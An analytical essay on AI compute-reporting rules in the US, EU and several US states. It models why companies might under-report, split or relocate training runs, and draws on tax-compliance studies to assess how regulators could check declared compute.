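# Incentives to Disclose Compute When a Report Can Lead to Restriction

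## Compute reports and the restrictions that can follow them

Compute reporting rules require AI developers, cloud providers or chip owners to tell a government how much computation goes into their AI models, or how much hardware they hold for it. The United States introduced compute reporting by executive order in October 2023, the European Union included it in its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same measure. Governments want to know who is building the most powerful models, if possible before those models are released.

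Governments have to get most of their information about compute from the companies they might then decide to regulate. If an honest report can lead to a restriction (a licence requirement, a refusal, a cap or a costly duty), a company has a reason to underreport, to split the work into pieces too small to require a report, or to do it in another country. The strength of this incentive depends a good deal on what the law allows or requires the government to do with a report.

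### What a report contains and who files it

Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. Work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that have a fractional part. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. The amounts are so large that laws write them as 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much work.

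In a training run, a model learns from data by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that store what it has learned. Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training on broad data, after which the developer fine-tunes the model for particular uses. Technical estimates often cover only the final pre-training run, while some laws count all the compute. This difference matters to anyone hoping to stay under a compute threshold by splitting the work.

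A cluster is a set of machines connected fast enough to train one model together. The American proposal of 2024 set its threshold at a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would finish a 10^26-operation run in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run slower than their theoretical speed, so they would take longer. A chip holding is all the AI chips that one actor owns or controls, whether they are in one cluster or several.

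Regulators settled on compute because little else about an unfinished model can be measured. More compute generally means a more capable model, developers can estimate it before training begins, and it costs so much that universities and small firms stay well under the threshold. But compute is an imprecise measure of capability. About every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling their training compute would, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, so models trained just under a fixed threshold become more capable each year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, therefore recommends using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and advises against using them to track a given level of capability.

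Developers report their training runs, cloud providers report the clusters they operate to rent out computing power, and chip sellers disclose their buyers and quantities when they apply for export licences. A treaty could also require states to report on behalf of everyone in their territory, as they already do with nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes institutions on that pattern, but none exists yet. Reports of run sizes and chip holdings are status reports, which state lawful facts. They call for different handling from confessions, which are reports of one's own violations, because a company with a large training run has not broken a rule.

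### Reports that only inform

The American survey of 2024 came closest to a compute report with no restriction attached. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models that could pose serious risks to security. It also covered anyone who acquired or held a large cluster. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information about the industrial base. The reporting thresholds were 10^26 operations for a training run, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. On 26 January 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. By September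 it had received initial responses from major developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

That month BIS proposed making the survey a regular requirement. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would email BIS every quarter about any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions about the company's security, its control of model weights and its red-team tests (trials in which testers attack a model to find its flaws), and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. BIS expected the thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold.

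The proposal did not give BIS power to refuse a training run. But the department wanted the data partly to decide whether it needed to act to make models safe and reliable enough for defence work, and whether to counteract dangerous capabilities that developers had found. The Defense Production Act bars publication of the answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. This protects a company's secrets from competitors but does much less to reassure a company worried about the government. An executive filling in the form in 2024 could reasonably have wondered whether later rules would go beyond reporting.

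President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, his Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to revise or rescind policies that stemmed from it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). There is no public sign that BIS repeated the survey. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), rested partly on the revoked order and seems to have gone no further. A public tracker of federal rules showed no final version in a copy from February 2026, and no formal withdrawal has surfaced.

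### Reports that bring further duties

With the order gone, American federal AI policy became what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "executive and voluntary", and the binding rules moved to the states. The European Union already had binding rules of its own. Under both the state and European rules, crossing a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a legal duty begins, brings continuing obligations.

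Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It is not entirely clear when a provider "knows" that a run will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that this happens when the company commits resources to pre-training, and they want the Commission to specify how certain the company has to be.

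California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach and requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027 (Legal 500, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and, according to a summary on Mondaq, goes further than the others by requiring an annual independent audit.

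| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Reports go to | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | European Commission | Fines scaled to worldwide turnover |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; separately, $1,000 a day for filing failures or false information |
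| Illinois SB 315 | A threshold defined in the act | Over $500 million a year | State emergency management agency and attorney general | $3 million per violation |

In California and New York, any company that crosses the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", which must publish a report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a safety framework and provide regular risk summaries, and only they face the million-dollar penalties. A start-up that trains a model past 10^26 operations on its investors' money therefore has duties under both laws but doesn't face the main sanctions for neglecting them. For a company just over the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual sales.

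As these guides describe them, neither law includes a routine filing of the FLOP figure. Each developer works out for itself whether it meets the compute threshold, and Legal 500 advises keeping a memorandum of the computing assumptions behind the answer. In New York, the total has to include later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications as well as the original training. A developer that wrongly puts its total below the threshold, by mistake or on purpose, never registers, so the state has no false figure to check and has to notice that the developer is missing.

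All these thresholds count training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no regime that imposes a duty based on inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer its users.

### Reports that come with a request for permission

Export control is the one area where regulators already approve or refuse a reported quantity of compute. American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries, and the application states the buyer and the number of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records released that month by a House committee chairman, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None of the chips had shipped by then. On 16 November, Commerce issued an interim rule aimed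 at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres outside China.

The Biden administration had tried to take this much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped chip exports to most of the world, and a country's cap could rise if its providers met security standards and agreed to strict reporting, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Unusually, this rewarded reporting with access to more chips. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained on more than 10^26 operations, with a presumption that BIS would refuse, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The size of a training run could therefore lead to a refusal, but only of permission to send the model abroad. The Trump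 administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. A draft replacement in early 2026 would have tied licences to the buyer's planned computing capacity; Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that it disappeared from the regulatory tracking system without explanation.

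No law in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026 lets an authority refuse a training run because of its reported size. The EU comes closest, since the Commission can make a provider restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but this power covers the sale of models that have already been trained. The claim is less certain for other countries. China had a compute threshold in a draft AI law by mid-2025, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

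Many proposals would create such a power. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on aircraft certification. Any developer planning a run above a large compute threshold would first need a "Training Authorization" from a regulator, which would require submitting details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities would grow and proof of security measures. The bills before Congress mostly apply at a later stage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which according to the article would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also cover training, because it would let a federal body set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models",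 of which compute is the most obvious. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, for systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

None of these is law. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any statute uncertain. Still, a company deciding in December 2026 how candid to be must consider the law it will face in 2028, and under several serious drafts of that law, a compute figure that is harmless to report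 today would become grounds for a refusal.

### Three ways to avoid the consequences

Under-reporting means giving a false low figure, or filing no report where one is due. Splitting means dividing one workload or chip holding so that each part falls below a threshold. In banking law, splitting cash deposits this way is called structuring. Relocation means moving the training, the chips or the company itself to a jurisdiction where no report is due. Under-reporting is illegal by definition, while splitting is illegal only if the law requires the parts to be counted together. Relocation is often legal, which makes it hard to punish.

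Little is known about how often AI companies do any of this. The American survey ran once, and the answers are confidential. California's law is less than a year old, New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect, and the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical means of verifying that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. It concludes that reporting in the American experiment was workable to administer, but that its accuracy has not been tested against anyone trying to cheat. Even the experts advising the Commission had to rely on limited data and informal conversations with AI company staff, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge.

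Evidence on compute reporting has to come largely from fields where people have had reasons to hide things from an authority for decades and where someone has counted the results: tax returns, declarations of nuclear material, and cash reports by banks. The comparison is imperfect because a tax office can learn from millions of filers, while BIS in 2024 expected at most 15 filers.

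## When reporting costs more than staying silent

A company that owes a compute report has two options, and either can cost it money. If it reports, it pays for the paperwork and runs the risk that the authority will respond with a restriction. If it stays silent, it has to keep the run hidden, and the authority may still find out, fine it and impose the restriction anyway. Economists who study law enforcement compare such options by expected cost, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The company reports when

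c + qL ≤ a + p(F + L′)

and hides when the left-hand side is larger.

On the left, c is the cost of the paperwork, q is the chance that a report brings a restriction, and L is the company's loss from that restriction. On the right, a is the cost of hiding the run, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, and L′ is the loss from a restriction imposed only after detection. L and L′ can differ a lot, because the company may have been selling the model for a year before the authority finds the run.

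Hiding a run takes work and creates risk even when it succeeds. Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute, because compute is so expensive. A company that wants to hide a run therefore has to falsify those accounts or keep them from people who would normally see them, and every employee who knows might later talk.

### An example in euros

The maximum fine in this example comes from Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The other numbers are invented, and so is the restriction, since EU law does not let the Commission refuse a training run. The example also assumes that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine.

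| Symbol | Meaning | Value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| c | Paperwork | 0 |
| q | Chance that a report brings a restriction | 0.2 |
| L | Loss from that restriction | 500 |
| a | Cost of hiding | 5 |
| p | Chance of detection | 0.3 |
| F | Maximum fine | 15, or 3% of turnover if that is higher |
| L′ | Loss from a late restriction | 200 |

Reporting costs any firm 0.2 × 500 = €100 million. For a firm with a turnover of €500 million or less, the maximum fine is €15 million, so silence costs 5 + 0.3 × (15 + 200) = €69.5 million, and the firm doesn't report. For a firm with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, so silence costs 5 + 0.3 × (1,500 + 200) = €515 million, and the firm reports.

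Any one of three changes would make the small firm report. The fine could rise to about €117 million, which the 3 percent rule reaches only at a turnover of about €3.9 billion. The chance of detection could rise from 0.3 to about 0.44. The chance that an honest report leads to a restriction could fall from 0.2 to about 0.14.

The fine adds little to the small firm's expected costs from silence. The late restriction accounts for 60 of the 69.5 total, and the fine for 4.5. Replacing the EU cap with California's maximum of $1 million (treating a dollar as a euro) would lower the total only to 65.3.

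The inequality assumes that the company cares only about its average loss. A cautious small firm would have even more reason to hide, because it has a 20 percent chance of losing 500 if it reports and a 30 percent chance of losing 215 if it stays silent. Reporting therefore has both the higher average loss and the higher maximum loss. For the large firm, silence is worse on both measures, because the firm could lose 1,700 if caught.

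Giving both firms the same stakes is also unrealistic, because a company a hundred times larger probably has more to lose from a blocked model. If L and L′ were ten times higher for the large firm, reporting would cost it 1,000 and silence 1,055, so it would still report. With those higher stakes and a turnover below about €44 billion, it would stay silent. Turnover is therefore a poor guide to whether a fine is large enough, particularly for a young company whose next model is worth far more than its current sales.

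### Confessing a violation and reporting a lawful run

The best-known result on self-reporting makes the problem look easy to solve. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who can each commit one kind of harmful act, which would benefit some of them more than others. The authority examines each person with probability p. An examination always reveals whether the person committed the act, and anyone who did pays a sanction s. People therefore commit the act if it is worth at least the expected sanction, ps, to them.

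Now the authority makes an offer: anyone who confesses faces a smaller but certain sanction r and avoids examination. A guilty person confesses if r is no more than ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, offenders expect the same sanction as before, so deterrence does not change. But enforcement becomes cheaper, because the authority does not need to examine people who have confessed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms break a rule, and the authority examines 30 percent of all firms and fines offenders 100. Without confessions, it carries out 300 examinations. If it offers a guaranteed fine of 30 to firms that confess, the 100 offenders come forward, and it examines 30 percent of the other 900, which is 270. It still has to examine innocent firms because the threat of examination makes the guilty ones confess. Kaplow and Shavell add that confession removes risk for offenders, who know what they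 will pay, and that the saving can disappear if processing confessions is expensive. At these rates, it would disappear once handling a confession and its payment cost more than about 43 percent of an examination.

In practice, offenders often stay silent anyway, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount for reporting may be too small. Some people underestimate the chance of detection or do not know that they have broken a rule, like a firm that has not realised that a chemical it uses is on a regulated list. Others know that their own chance of detection is low. This last reason matters most for compute, because a developer that trains a model on its own chips, for internal use, knows that its chance of detection is well below average. An authority that sets its terms for the average company will mostly get reports from companies it could have found anyway.

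The scheme works because r is a penalty whose size the authority can choose. Cutting r to ps doesn't weaken deterrence, which comes from the threat of examination. A status report is different because the company has done nothing wrong. Reporting exposes it to an expected loss of qL from a restriction meant to prevent harm from the model. The authority can offer a smaller restriction to companies that report, but this reduces the protection that the reports were meant to support.

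Worse, the companies the authority most needs to hear from have the most to lose by reporting. Suppose the authority refuses only runs it considers dangerous, and a small firm knows its planned run will look dangerous. Its q is then close to 1 instead of 0.2. Reporting costs the firm €500 million and silence still costs €69.5 million, so the fine would have to be about €1.45 billion, nearly a hundred times the cap, to make the firm report.

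Kaplow and Shavell assume that no sanction can exceed some maximum, which they say can be read as everything the offender owns. In their model, a confession never costs more than that maximum, but a restriction on compute can. A start-up with €50 million in the bank can lose a model worth €500 million, and no court could collect a fine that large from it. Kaplow and Shavell also have a version with several levels of harm, in which the authority most often examines the people who report the least harm. This version is closer to compute reporting because people report an amount.

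### The comparison with tax returns

A tax return is also a status report. Earning money is legal, but declaring it brings a tax bill. The standard economic model of tax evasion, which Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972 and Shlomo Yitzhaki revised in 1974, is a special case of the inequality. For each pound of tax due, declaring the income costs that pound for certain, so q = 1 and L = 1. A taxpayer who hides the income and gets caught still owes the pound, so L′ = 1, plus a penalty λ for each pound of tax evaded, which takes the place of F. If paperwork and hiding cost nothing, the taxpayer declares the income when 1 ≤ p(1 + λ) and hides it otherwise.

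With a 3 percent chance of detection and a penalty of half the tax, evading one pound of tax gains 95.5 pence on average. These figures are illustrative but close to reality. Dhami et al. (2007), in *Why Do People Pay Taxes*, put the expected return on evasion at between 91 and 98.5 percent, using observed detection rates and penalties. According to the studies they cite, only about 30 percent of taxpayers evade, after allowing for honest mistakes, even though at such returns all of them should hide some income.

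The model therefore predicts far more hiding than occurs, at least among taxpayers. Some people may pay because they think they ought to. For others, the chance of detection is higher than the audit rate because the tax office has a second source of information about their income. It isn't clear that either explanation applies to an AI company. A company with a legal department is more likely than a household to work out the expected penalty for staying silent, but it also has more people who would have to keep the secret.

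So the inequality is more useful for predicting which way a rule change will push companies than how many will hide. A 30 percent evasion rate is also concerning when there are so few filers. If the same rate applied to compute reporting, with BIS's upper estimate of 15 filers, four or five companies would be hiding something, probably including those with the most to lose from a restriction.

### When the company has to give notice

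The example took L and L′ as given, but both depend on when the authority learns about the run. Under the EU AI Act, the two-week notice period starts when the provider knows that its model will cross the threshold. A developer becomes more certain of its compute estimate as training approaches, and Erben and colleagues identify six points at which the developer could give notice.

| Point | When | What the developer knows | Drawback of notice at this point |
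|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate model size, maximum available compute | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model architecture, rough size, amount of training data | Compute estimates still substantially uncertain |
| Scaling experiments (small test runs) | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | The method may still change |
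| Commitment of resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed hardware | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Much of the money is already committed |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Exact total | Too late to prevent anything |

They recommend the fourth point, when the developer has a confident estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. Their timing is not entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the study they suggest that a developer would have this estimate one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, but that it typically settles its compute allocation three to four weeks before. The difference matters to a regulator that needs a month to prepare an evaluation.

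How much a restriction costs the company depends on when it comes. Suppose the model in the example costs €200 million to train and would earn €700 million in sales. A refusal before training costs the company its €500 million profit, which is L. If the authority finds an unreported run after training but before the first sale, and can keep the model off the market, the company loses the full €700 million, because it has already spent the training money. If the authority finds the run after €500 million of sales, the company has only €200 million left to lose, which is L′ in the example. The small firm therefore reports if it expects the authority to catch up while at least about €302 million of sales are still to come, even with the fine at €15 million. A regulator that finds hidden runs quickly needs much smaller fines than one that finds them after two years.

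Early notice can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. Article 52(2) of the Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. At the fourth point there is no model to test, so Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could cite similar existing models. A company whose test results would support its argument after training has only these comparisons to offer beforehand. If the authority could refuse runs at that stage, q would be highest when the company had the least evidence in its favour.

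Staged reporting reduces this problem. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice once the developer has settled its compute allocation, a fuller report after training, and another when the model is final. The first notice would cover the planned hardware, the expected efficiency, the estimation method, and the shortest and longest training times. The authority could then check the estimate without expecting the developer to predict how an untrained model will behave. But staging helps only if the authority leaves its major decisions until the later stages.

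A reporting duty that starts when a company knows it will cross the compute threshold also gives the company a reason to avoid knowing. A developer could commit formally to a run just below the threshold and extend it once it saw good results. Some developers may also be moving towards continuous training, where they keep updating a model and compute accumulates with no clear start or end. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when the provider commits to a training programme that it projects will cross the threshold within a set period. Anyone enforcing that rule would need to see the projections, which the provider writes itself.

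### Whether silence gives a company away

There is an argument that none of this matters much because silence is itself informative. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981 about sellers who know the quality of their product. A seller can prove its quality or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Buyers assume that a silent seller's product is mediocre, so sellers with better products prove their quality. Buyers then think less of those who are still silent, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to do the same, until only the worst say nothing. Economists call this unravelling.

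Developers with small runs want the regulator to know how little compute they used. Suppose a regulator knows that five developers have each completed a run, of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times 10^25 FLOP, but not who completed which. It treats each silent developer as if its run were the average of the silent group. At first the average is 3, so the developers at 1 and 2 report to get lighter treatment. The average of the rest rises to 4, so the developer at 3 reports. The average then rises to 4.5, so the developer at 4 reports. Only the developer at 5 is still silent, so the regulator knows the size of its run too.

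This result depends on the regulator knowing that every silent developer has a run to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price, such as earnings forecasts. In his model, managers publish good news but can stay silent about bad news, because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news at all.

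A regulator facing hundreds of companies that might be training large models is in the same position as Dye's investors. Suppose it thinks each company has a 10 percent chance of having completed one of the five runs above. Its best guess for a silent company is a tenth of the average run of 3 times 10^25 FLOP, or 0.3 times 10^25. Even the developer with the smallest run appears to have used less compute if it stays silent, so nobody reports voluntarily and the unravelling never starts. A legal duty to report makes this silence an offence, but the regulator still has to find out which silent companies were required to report.

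The other assumptions do not hold very well for compute either. Developers can lie, and small lies are hard to catch. Erben and colleagues describe estimating training compute either from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, and they would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. If a developer used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 0.9 × 10^25, the declared figure would be under the EU threshold and the discrepancy would be within the normal error. Few developers publish their training compute, so a regulator also learns little when one more company does not. Even a regulator that guesses correctly may need stronger evidence before it can legally act.

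For the best-known developers, though, the argument has some force. Only a few companies own enough chips for a run above the EU threshold, and a regulator could list them. In 2024, BIS proposed that companies confirm when they had "nothing left to report". This would have removed the ambiguity Dye described, at least for companies that had reported before, because a company with a hidden run would have had to lie in writing. The European Commission can also ask a provider for its technical documentation, so a provider it already suspects cannot just stay silent.

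A released model's scores on standard tests are also evidence of how much compute was used to train it. Erben and colleagues propose estimating training compute from these scores and investigating models that perform unusually well for the amount declared. This check can't distinguish an efficient developer from a dishonest one, so an unusual result is a reason to ask questions, not proof of underreporting. The check also doesn't cover models that a company trains and uses only internally.

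### What a company gains by reporting

The inequality so far includes only the costs of reporting, but reporting can also bring benefits. If B is the value of those benefits, the left-hand side becomes c + qL − B. In the example, the small firm reports if B is at least €30.5 million. To get the same result from the fine alone, the authority would have to raise it by about €102 million, because the firm pays the fine only if it is caught, which happens three times in ten. A reward that every reporter receives therefore adds more than three times as much to the incentive to report as an equal increase in the fine.

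Legal certainty is one such benefit. A provider that has notified the Commission knows which duties apply to it and can argue for an exemption under Article 52(2). A provider that stays silent risks a fine and withdrawal from the market, and it carries that risk into every investment round and large contract. It may still face the duties, because the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, even if the model is below the compute threshold. How much legal certainty matters to a provider depends on whether investors and customers ask about notification. If a bank bought AI services only from providers that had notified, a silent provider could not win its contract.

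Market access is not in itself a reward for reporting, because a company that hides successfully sells its model in Europe just like a company that reports. The silent company loses that access if the authority finds out, and the inequality already includes this loss in L′. Access becomes a reward only when the authority ties it to reporting, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done by giving companies that accepted security and reporting conditions their own chip allowances. Chips suit this purpose because a buyer needs them before training starts, before it has anything to hide.

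## Under-reporting: what tax compliance shows about a second source of information

An understated figure is easier to challenge than a missing report. An authority that doubts a figure knows which company to ask and can demand the calculation behind it. When a company files nothing, the authority first has to discover that there was something to report, as nuclear inspectors do with undeclared sites.

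European law deals with false figures better than with missing ones. The technical documentation that the Commission can request must state the training compute, training time and energy used, and even providers far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold must keep it. A provider that understates its compute to stay under the threshold therefore has to falsify this documentation too. But the Commission can request the documentation only if it knows the provider exists.

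Tax offices have dealt with both problems for much longer. The remedy that seems to work best for them is to have someone other than the taxpayer report the same income.

### The Danish audits

The best evidence for this comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

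The audits showed that evasion was close to zero on income that an employer or a bank had also reported, but substantial on income for which the tax office relied on the taxpayer's own report, as with much self-employed income. Evasion was modest overall because most Danish income reaches the tax office through a second source. Earlier audits and threatening letters made people declare more of their self-reported income, but had no effect on income with a second source, where there was hardly any evasion to correct.

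This partly explains why so many people pay tax when the standard model predicts that they would all cheat. Suppose an employer's report raises the chance of detection from 3 percent to 95 percent. If the penalty is half the tax, evading £1 of tax then costs £1.43 on average in tax and penalties, compared with 4.5 pence for income that the tax office has no other record of. It can therefore make financial sense for someone to report their salary but hide what they earn from weekend work.

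The experiment randomised the audits and the letters, but not whether an employer also reported a person's income. Self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways that affect how much they hide. Audits can also miss hidden income, so the true rate of under-reporting for self-reported income is probably higher. Everyone in the sample had filed a return, so the study doesn't cover people who never file, who are the nearest equivalent of a developer with an undeclared run.

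### The Ecuadorian letters

Companies are a closer comparison than households, and Ecuador's tax authority ran something like the experiment a compute regulator would want. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) uses records for about 88,500 firms. Ecuadorian firms that want to deduct their purchases must list what they bought from each supplier. The authority could calculate a minimum for a firm's sales by adding up what its customers claimed to have bought from it and checking this against credit card, customs and bank records.

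The authority had collected these lists digitally since 2007 but barely used them before 2011. In 24 percent of filings, the firm declared less revenue than other parties had already reported, so collecting records without checking them evidently does little to keep firms honest.

In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent firms almost 8,000 emails about gaps in their earlier returns and asked them to file corrected ones. Some firms received more than one email. In the first round, which covered returns for 2008, the authority told firms only that there was a gap. In later rounds it stated the revenue it had calculated.

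| | Emails about 2008 | Emails about 2009 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 3,136 | 4,857 |
| Did the email state the authority's figure? | No | Yes |
| Firms that filed a correction | 19% | 11% for 2009, 16% for 2010 |
| Correcting firms that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 39% for 2009, 35% for 2010 |
| Extra revenue declared per dollar of gap, among firms that raised their revenue | 36 cents | 93 cents |

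Firms that were told the figure mostly admitted to exactly that amount, although it was only a minimum. Firms that had to guess admitted to much less. A regulator that shows a developer its evidence should likewise expect the developer to admit only to the chips rented from the provider the regulator has heard about.

The extra revenue brought in very little tax because the firms also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. On average, a correcting firm declared $86,036 more revenue and $80,184 more costs, and paid $1,851 more tax. The line that firms changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is very hard to check. The emails brought in about $2 million, whereas the firms notified about 2009 and 2010 would have owed about $193 million more if they had all accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else.

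Carrillo and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the new costs were real, but they give good reasons to doubt that most firms were correcting honest mistakes. Over a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, which is hard to do by accident when the missing revenue is often more than $50,000. If firms had forgotten part of their business, the profit rate on that part should have resembled the rate on the rest, but the two were not correlated.

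Most firms never replied. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if the notice had been delivered by hand. The authority had used email to save money, and some emails went to dead addresses. Firms with large gaps were about as likely to ignore the authority as firms with small ones.

The study has no randomly chosen control group. The authority picked firms with large gaps, and Carrillo and colleagues compare each firm's returns before and after the email. This comparison is reasonably safe because firms that got no email almost never corrected old returns in the same months. But the results describe the firms the authority most wanted to catch, in a country where it had trouble punishing them. The results also concern past years, so they show how firms changed their paperwork but not whether a firm that expects such checks will run its business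 differently.

### The figure that only the developer knows

Compute reports have their own version of "Other Administrative Costs". Erben and colleagues give this formula for calculating training compute from hardware:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. In language model training it is typically between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. A regulator can get the number of chips and the hours from a cloud provider's bill, and the peak speed from the chip maker's published figures, but it would usually depend on the developer for utilisation.

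Suppose a developer rents 8,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 60 days. At full speed they would perform about 4.1 × 10^25 operations. The developer reached 40 percent of that, or 1.7 × 10^25, so it owes the European Commission a notice. Instead it claims a utilisation of 22 percent, which lowers the reported total to 0.9 × 10^25. A utilisation of 22 percent is ordinary and consistent with everything the cloud provider told the regulator.

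The developer could also say that some of the chip time went to other work, such as failed experiments or answering users' queries. Hardware records show how hard the chips worked, but not for what purpose. Some of these claims would not be lies, because sources disagree about which compute counts. For example, developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model. Erben and colleagues would mostly leave the compute used to generate it out of the total, while a recital in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A company near the threshold could choose the reading that gives a lower total and have a lawyer defend it.

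### Comparing two estimates of the same run

Erben and colleagues' main proposal for checking declared compute is to make developers calculate it a second way, from the model itself:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

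The formula is simple but surprisingly accurate. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta trained the model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If we assume that training took 70 days, the hardware formula gives between 2.0 and 5.9 × 10^25, depending on where utilisation fell in its normal range. The detailed estimate is near the middle of this range, which is some reassurance, but the range is wide enough to include many other values.

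When developers publish everything needed for both calculations, the results are close. The factor of two between honest estimates arises when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, and it is far below the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues would count as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP but reported 0.9 × 10^25 in one of its two estimates would show a gap of about 5.6 times, which is well outside the honest range but still below the tenfold threshold.

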